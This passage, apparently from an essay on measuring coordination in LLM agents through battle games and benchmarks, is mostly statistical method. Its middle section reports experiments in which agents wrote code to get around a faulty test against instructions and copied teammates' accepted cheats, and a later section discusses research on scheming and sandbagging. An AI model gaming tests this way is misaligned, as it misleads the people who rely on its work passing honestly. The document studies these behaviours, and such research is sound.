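Small samples can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each result with scrambled versions of the same data. One version swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the round's total the same but removes any lasting roles. Others disrupt the timing to break the links between agents across rounds. Riedl also used a baseline of simulated agents that each follow a binary search and ignore the others.

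| | Plain | Persona | Persona, told to think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Synergy beyond the independent-search baseline, in a finer-grained test | No | No | Yes |

Telling agents to think about the others made them differ from one another more consistently and made the group's error more predictable. Using three agents to predict that error worked no better than using the best pair, so the structure was mostly pairwise.

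However, the evidence for synergy is mixed. On the main pairwise test, synergy was least common in the groups told to think about others, and these groups came out ahead only under the stricter baseline. On the whole-group test, about 3.5 percent of groups were individually significant, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. The positive result comes from pooling the groups. In a plain-language summary, Riedl (2026) credits the third prompt with "strong, sustained emergence capacity", which is hard to reconcile with the 18 percent.

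The three prompts also didn't produce significantly different success rates. Riedl finds that groups did better when synergy and redundancy were both high, and argues that a team needs both a shared goal and different contributions from its members. That seems plausible, but the estimated effect of the third prompt on success through synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

Some of the role-taking came from the prompt, so in the terms used for focus fire, it was partly a supplied tactic. The third version told agents to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower and to adjust their guesses to complement the group. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can change how a group behaves, but weaker evidence that the agents discovered a division of labour.

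#### Using the method on focus fire

Applying this to a battle would require separate agents and a record of each agent's target in every volley. The three-against-three fight in the worked example lasts six volleys, far too few to estimate these quantities, so the researcher would have to pool many fights and use broad categories, such as whether each agent attacked the weakest enemy.

Agents can't see the other players in the guessing game, but they all see the same enemies in a battle and so could pick the same target without coordinating. The analysis would have to account for health, distance and previous targets before treating any remaining dependence between the agents' choices as coordination.

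Scrambled data wouldn't be a sufficient control either. The two shooters who chose at random produced a full bit of synergy without coordinating, because the rules of the game made the kill depend on both shots. Scrambling the timing would break the link between shots and deaths, so the test would wrongly count these shooters as coordinated. A better baseline would be simulated agents with the same individual habits, choosing independently in the same battle.

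Researchers could also look at how agents divide their shots. In focus fire, agents mostly duplicate each other's actions, which shared habits easily explain. Firing exactly enough shots to kill one enemy and sending the rest at another requires agents to act differently from each other, which is much harder to explain by a common cue.

### When agents can talk

Tessera and colleagues' Alem benchmark gives agents a harder coordination problem and lets them send messages. Teams of three explore, mine, build and fight in a survival world. Some tasks, including attacks on certain enemies, require two or three agents to act on the same object in the same step. These tasks closely resemble focus fire. Others are handovers, in which one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a few steps.

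Thirteen language models averaged about 6 percent of the maximum reward, and nothing else came near the maximum either. On the hardest setting, a script that could see the whole world scored 11.4 percent, and three of the researchers, playing for up to two hours, scored 22.1 percent. The human team got through only 455 of a possible 10,000 steps, so it might have scored more if it had kept playing.

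The benchmark scores coordination separately from ordinary progress.

| Hardest setting | Ordinary progress | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Best agents after a billion steps of MARL | 13.6% | 17.6% |

GPT-5.4 nearly matched Gemini at ordinary tasks but did much worse at joint ones, so an agent can play well without being good at working with others. Tasks that required agents to act at the same time were especially hard. On tasks where acting alone earned nothing, Gemini collected only 18 percent of the available reward, and the next-best models collected 9 percent.

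When the researchers then removed the messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 percent, while its ordinary progress fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. This is much better evidence of coordination than a high agreement rate, because it shows that the joint behaviour depended on communication between the agents. Gemini often used its messages to propose a shared target or specify when to act.

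All six teams of different models scored lower on coordination than the average for the same models playing with their own copies. The average gap was 3.3 points. Shared habits may explain some of this, since copies that write and plan alike have less to negotiate, but six teams are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

Messages can affect agents without helping the group. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested groups of agents, each a separate copy of a model that could see only the nearby squares of a grid but could broadcast short anonymous messages. In several tasks, the messages an agent had received predicted its next action better than what it could see. But the content of the messages was only weakly related to whether the group succeeded. The messages may also have influenced actions less than this suggests, because nearby agents face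 similar situations and would write about the same things that prompt their neighbours to act.

A model that scores low on one benchmark may still cooperate. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents from the GPT-5.4 family, without being asked, saved their half of a result for others in 48 of 50 trials and read another agent's value in all 50. GPT-6 Astra depended more on its instructions. Without a generic workflow instruction, three quarters of its agents never saved their own half after finding the shared store empty.

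### Changing what the teammate does

The most direct test is to change one agent's behaviour and see whether another's changes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, preregistering the design and analysis before collecting the data. The experiments studied cheating on programming tasks, but their design would suit a battle game well.

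Each agent received a problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test, but 7 percent of agents working alone did so anyway. That rate is the baseline for what agents tend to do on their own. In focus fire, the equivalent baseline is the target an agent would choose with no teammates.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In later experiments Vaid planted the record, so the first cheat no longer depended on anything the agents had in common, and a shared disposition can't explain the difference in those experiments.

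One especially useful control showed that an apparent effect of being in a team came from the wording of the instructions. In the first round, before agents could see any teammate's work, 33 percent of those in teams cheated. Their instructions contained an extra sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests was accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams when Vaid removed it from their instructions.

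Vaid also varied what the record said about the same cheat. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. So approval mattered, but many agents also seem to have copied simply because the record showed them a method that worked. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw the accepted cheat.

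In another experiment, Vaid connected 256 agents in networks, each with one planted cheater. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This comparison is harder to interpret than the results from the planted records, because some problems are easier to cheat on than others, and that alone could make cheaters and cheating neighbours appear together.

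Vaid acknowledges that the experiments cover only programming problems with one faulty test, and that one model accounts for about four fifths of the agents. The experiments don't show that language models copy one another's targets in battle.

A battle version could pit two shooters, each dealing 10 damage, against several identical enemies. The experimenter first records which enemy the second agent attacks when alone, then picks the first agent's target at random and shows that target to the second agent before the second agent chooses. If the second agent attacks the right-hand enemy 10 percent of the time alone and 70 percent of the time after seeing its teammate do so, the difference is the teammate's influence. The instructions must stay the same in both conditions, or the result could be another effect of wording.

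Influence still isn't quite coordination, because an agent might copy its teammate when it shouldn't. Changing the enemies' health would show the difference.

| The second agent | Enemies with 10 health | Enemies with 20 health |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its own habit | Same choice as when alone | Same choice as when alone |
| Copies its teammate | Joins in and wastes its shot | Joins in and completes the kill |
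| Coordinates | Attacks another enemy | Joins in and completes the kill |

The no-overkill script that Churchill and colleagues describe would pass this test. An agent can therefore coordinate its fire by following a fixed rule, so coordination alone doesn't show that it reasoned about the battle.

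## How much can a handful of scenarios prove?

An average win rate like AVA's is based on a sample of scenarios, such as three Marines against three, and a sample of battles within each scenario. Papers usually give error margins for the battles. But most claims about an agent's tactics concern how it would fight in scenarios it has never faced, and for those claims the number of scenarios matters much more than the number of battles.

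### Luck within one scenario

Suppose an agent wins 15 of 20 battles in a scenario. Its true win rate, meaning the share it would win over a very large number of battles there, could be well above or below 75 percent. One standard 95% interval, Wilson's, contains every true rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of battles. Here it runs from about 53 to 89 percent, so the agent might be barely better than even or might win nearly nine battles in ten.

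An agent that loses all 20 battles may still be able to win some. With a true win rate of 17 percent, it would lose 20 in a row about 2.4 percent of the time (0.83²⁰), so a 95 percent interval for its win rate extends to about 17 percent. Ma and colleagues treat zero win rates on complex maps as "genuine capability ceilings". They argue that the software must have been working because the open model Qwen3-VL-30B won 90 percent of its battles in another scenario. That makes a general fault unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a fault on one map. Twenty losses are also too few to distinguish an agent that never wins from one that wins one battle in ten.

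It isn't entirely clear how many battles are behind GPT-4o's figures. Some captions mention 20 episodes, or battles, and others mention five seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. But 20 battles can only produce win rates that are multiples of 5 percent, and most of GPT-4o's aren't. The error margins for the language models fit 100 battles instead. For example, Ma and colleagues report 81 ± 3.9 and 50 ± 5.0, and the usual formula for a standard error gives exactly that:

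√(0.81 × 0.19 / 100) = 0.039  and  √(0.50 × 0.50 / 100) = 0.050

With 20 battles, the margins would be 8.8 and 11.2. Perhaps GPT-4o fought 20 battles on each of five seeds, 100 in total. The Qwen models' win rates are all multiples of 5, so they could have come from 20 battles per scenario.

These margins are single standard errors, so a 95% interval is about twice as wide. For 81 wins in 100 battles, it runs from about 72 to 87 percent.

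Luck may not be the only thing that changes a result. Two scenarios in the Qwen table, "vlm_attention_1" and "mixed_units", appear to be the same battle, because an earlier draft gives the first exactly the armies that the current version gives the second. Qwen3-VL-30B won 90 percent of its battles under one name and 60 percent under the other. If the scenarios are the same, luck would produce a gap at least that large only about 6 percent of the time, so the two tests may have differed in some other way, such as the prompt.

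### Why more battles hardly help

GPT-4o's win rates in the twelve AVACraft scenarios range from 0 to 81 percent. Their mean is 31 percent and their standard deviation is about 28 points. If the scenarios were a random sample from some larger collection, a 95% interval for GPT-4o's average over the whole collection would be

31 ± 2.2 × 28 / √12

or roughly 13 to 49 percent. (The multiplier is 2.2 instead of 1.96 because twelve scenarios give only a rough estimate of how much scenarios vary.)

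Luck within the battles accounts for very little of that width. With 100 battles per scenario, it would move the average by at most 3 points in either direction. We therefore know fairly well how GPT-4o did in these twelve scenarios, but not how well it would do in others.

The next table shows what the researchers could have learned by distributing the battles differently, assuming new scenarios would vary as much as the twelve did.

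| Scenarios | Battles in each | Total battles | 95% margin on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | ±18 points |
| 12 | 10,000 | 120,000 | ±18 points |
| 120 | 10 | 1,200 | ±5 points |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | ±3 points |

Running a hundred times as many battles in the same scenarios would barely reduce the margin of error, but using ten times as many scenarios, with the same total number of battles, would cut it by more than two thirds.

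### Hand-picked scenarios

The interval from 13 to 49 percent assumes a random sample, but AVACraft's scenarios were not drawn at random. Ma and colleagues describe them as "carefully designed", and each is meant to test particular skills, such as kiting or the use of terrain. The average therefore depends on the mix of skills the designers chose. Adding four more scenarios like GPT-4o's best would have raised its average to about 43 percent, while adding four in which it never won would have lowered it to about 23 percent.

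The tested scenarios also leave out some important kinds of battle. Of AVACraft's 21 scenarios, the Qwen tests cover all eleven single-player ones without special abilities, one of the four single-player ones with abilities, and none of the six two-player ones. Yet Ma and colleagues criticise SMAC for leaving out most abilities, and write that a Marine without Stimpack is "essentially a different unit". By that standard, the Qwen results provide little evidence of how well the models use a complete army.

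Adding scenarios wouldn't make the set more representative if the same people picked them in the same way. The researchers would have to define the battles they want to draw conclusions about, such as those in online games between ranked players, and then sample scenarios from them at random. Without such a sample, it makes more sense to report results separately for each skill than to average them.

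A small, hand-picked set of scenarios can still be good enough to compare two agents, because both face the same ones. Qwen3-VL-30B did better than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B in ten of the table's 13 rows and equally well in the other three. If size made no difference, the larger model would come out ahead in all ten only about one time in a thousand. Its average lead was 11.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 20. But two model sizes are too few to support Ma and colleagues' claim that the jump demonstrates AVACraft's ability to measure scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with a model's size. Any number of curves pass through two points.

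### The best moment of many

Case studies add another layer of selection. AVA makes two decisions per second, so 100 half-minute battles contain about 6,000 decisions. A researcher who wants to illustrate good tactics will naturally look for a clear example among them.

Even agents that choose targets at random will eventually produce an example of focus fire. In the three-against-three example, a volley of one shot from each unit deals 27 damage, so two volleys at the same target kill an enemy with 45 health.

 

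If three shooters pick targets at random from three enemies, they all hit the same enemy in the first volley one time in nine. They all hit it again in the second volley, and kill it, one time in 27. They therefore open with perfect focus fire in one battle out of 243. A researcher who watched 300 of these battles would have a 71 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and one who watched 1,000 would have a 98 percent chance.

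A complete recording of a battle is much better evidence against luck than a screenshot. If the enemy spreads its fire, so that all three shooters survive, random choices would produce perfect focus fire throughout in only one battle out of 7,776.

A more realistic worry than random targeting is that AVA focuses its fire all the time, including when it shouldn't. Such an agent would still produce plenty of good examples, and the bad ones would be missing from the case studies. Ma and colleagues give no counts alongside their case studies, so we can't tell how typical the examples are.

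### What to count

A study that claims its agents use focus fire should at least report how often they used it, how often it was the right choice, and how often they used it in defeats.

A count of focus fire should include only volleys in which at least two units could each have hit at least two enemies. When one enemy is left, every shot at it looks like focus fire. Two of the twelve scenarios in the Qwen tests have only one enemy from the start, so they can't contribute to the count.

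Suppose a researcher records 1,000 volleys with a real choice, and works out the best option in each by simulating the alternatives.

| | Focusing was best | Spreading was best |
|---|---|---|
| Agent focused | 400 | 300 |
| Agent spread | 100 | 200 |

This agent focused its fire in 70 percent of the volleys, including 400 that would be good examples for a case study. But it focused 80 percent of the time when that was right and 60 percent of the time when it was wrong, so its choices depended only modestly on the situation. An agent that always focused would have supplied 500 good examples without using any judgement.

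Defeats matter because an agent might focus its fire just as often when it loses, in which case the tactic probably doesn't decide its battles. Comparing wins with losses can mislead, though, because a winning side soon has fewer enemies to choose from, so its units will share targets more often by accident. Using only the first few volleys of each battle would reduce this problem.

The same counts for three simple players would help interpret the agent's figures. A random player would show how much focus fire happens by chance and how easy the scenario is to win. A player whose units always attack the nearest enemy would show how often units share a target just because they stand close together. A scripted player that attacks the weakest enemy, or one that also avoids overkill, would show how well a fixed rule can perform.

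These baselines take little time to build. A programmer could write a nearest-target script in minutes, whereas Ma and colleagues needed about 65 to 80 hours on two high-end graphics processors to train a MARL agent for the battle with three Marines a side. Simple scripts can also play small battles well, as the early StarCraft studies showed.

### Winning without looking

MARL researchers ran into a related problem with fixed scenarios several years ago. *SMACv2* reports an experiment in which each unit's policy received only the unit's identity and the current time step. The policy had no information about enemies or teammates, so it could learn only which orders to give at which time steps.

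On several of the original SMAC maps, including the one with two Stalkers and three Zealots a side, these policies did as well as policies with normal observations. With eight Marines against nine, they did much worse than the normal policies but still won often. Policies of this kind learned to play well on 10 of the 14 maps with at least one of two training methods.

A unit can take part in focus fire without seeing its target if both armies always start in the same places and the enemy always behaves in nearly the same way. Under those conditions, a fixed rule such as "attack enemy 2 at step 14" works as well as a decision based on enemy 2's health.

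In response, *SMACv2* randomizes the unit types and starting positions in every battle, so the enemies may start opposite the agent's units or surround them. The time-step policies then failed to learn a good strategy on any map. In the new battles, enemy health was the most useful observation for predicting a trained system's estimate of its future reward, as one would expect if targeting depends on the state of the battle.

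A zero-shot language model can't memorise a sequence of orders for a map, because it doesn't train on the map. But the people who build the scaffold can fit it to the test scenarios by watching battles and revising the prompts. The problem is more direct for systems such as LLM-SMAC, which keep trying scripts until one wins on a fixed map, since a script may win because of where the units start. In both cases, researchers could test the finished system on new starting positions.

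Ma and colleagues object that random armies are often unrealistic. In competitive play, an army reflects a player's strategy and the technology available at that point in the game, so skill with arbitrary combinations of units isn't the same as skill at StarCraft. This is a good objection to using random armies to test whether an agent plays like a professional, but a weaker one to using them to test whether it reasons or recalls, because recall should help least with unusual armies. AVACraft's own mixed-unit battle, in which neither side has two units of the same type, isn't typical of competitive play either.

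Researchers could also make scenarios both realistic and random by sampling armies and positions from recorded games. They would have to exclude any games in the agent's database, which for AVA includes professional replays.

### The lesson of ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how research on teaching language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s relied too heavily on striking examples. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Nobody had worked out how often such combinations would turn up by chance, so this apparent new name for the swan may have been a coincidence.

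The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to confirm these findings, recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. His counts showed that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, had likewise been responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

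Summerfield and colleagues examine research on whether AI systems scheme, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. They argue that this research often relies on anecdotes, lacks proper controls, doesn't specify what would count as evidence, and attributes beliefs and desires to models without good reason. They recommend reporting how often a behaviour occurs and under what circumstances, and comparing it with a condition that could rule out a more ordinary explanation.

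In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, models told to give wrong answers to certain questions did worse on them than models told to answer correctly. The study had a control condition, but models that simply follow instructions would be expected to produce the same result. Similarly, if an agent focuses its fire more often when its prompt contains a focus-fire plan, that shows only that it follows the plan.

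Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and worked on several of the criticised papers, welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. But he argued that the need for controls depends on the claim. They are essential for claims about how likely a model is to do something, because instructions can make a model do almost anything. They are less important for showing that a model can do something, provided the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident. He strongly disagreed with the advice on language, saying that terms such as "belief" and "desire" are often the most appropriate descriptions of what a model does.

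Summerfield and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They compare an anecdote to a tennis player's wrong line call, which could be cheating or an honest mistake, and say that we can tell which only from a repeated pattern. They also concede that a quick, rough study is sometimes worth publishing because AI changes much faster than chimpanzees do.

### When a few examples are enough

One good example can refute a claim that something never happens. AVA's wins refute the claim that a general-purpose vision-language model could never win a StarCraft II battle without training on the game. The battle in which AVA divided its fire refutes the claim that it always sends every unit against one enemy. Small studies can establish such points with little effort, and they can show other researchers where a larger study would be worthwhile.

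Demanding too much evidence is also risky. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how scientists, wary of treating animals like people, long underestimated the minds of apes, crows and octopuses. The neurobiologist Gilestro describes a related error he calls the mimicry trap, in which someone who presumes that a system can't be intelligent accepts that it performed well but dismisses the performance as imitation. A researcher who attributed every successful use of focus fire to recall, whatever the test, would make this mistake.

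Researchers can decide before a test which choices would count as reasoned. They could prepare ten versions of the battle between enemies X and Y, with new names and numbers each time, so that X is the better first target in five and Y in the other five. An agent that guessed would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, and one that always attacked the weaker enemy would get five right. If some versions also made the more dangerous enemy the wrong choice, always attacking the more dangerous enemy would fail too. Ten such battles would reveal more about how an agent chooses its targets than 100 in which attacking the weakest enemy is always right.
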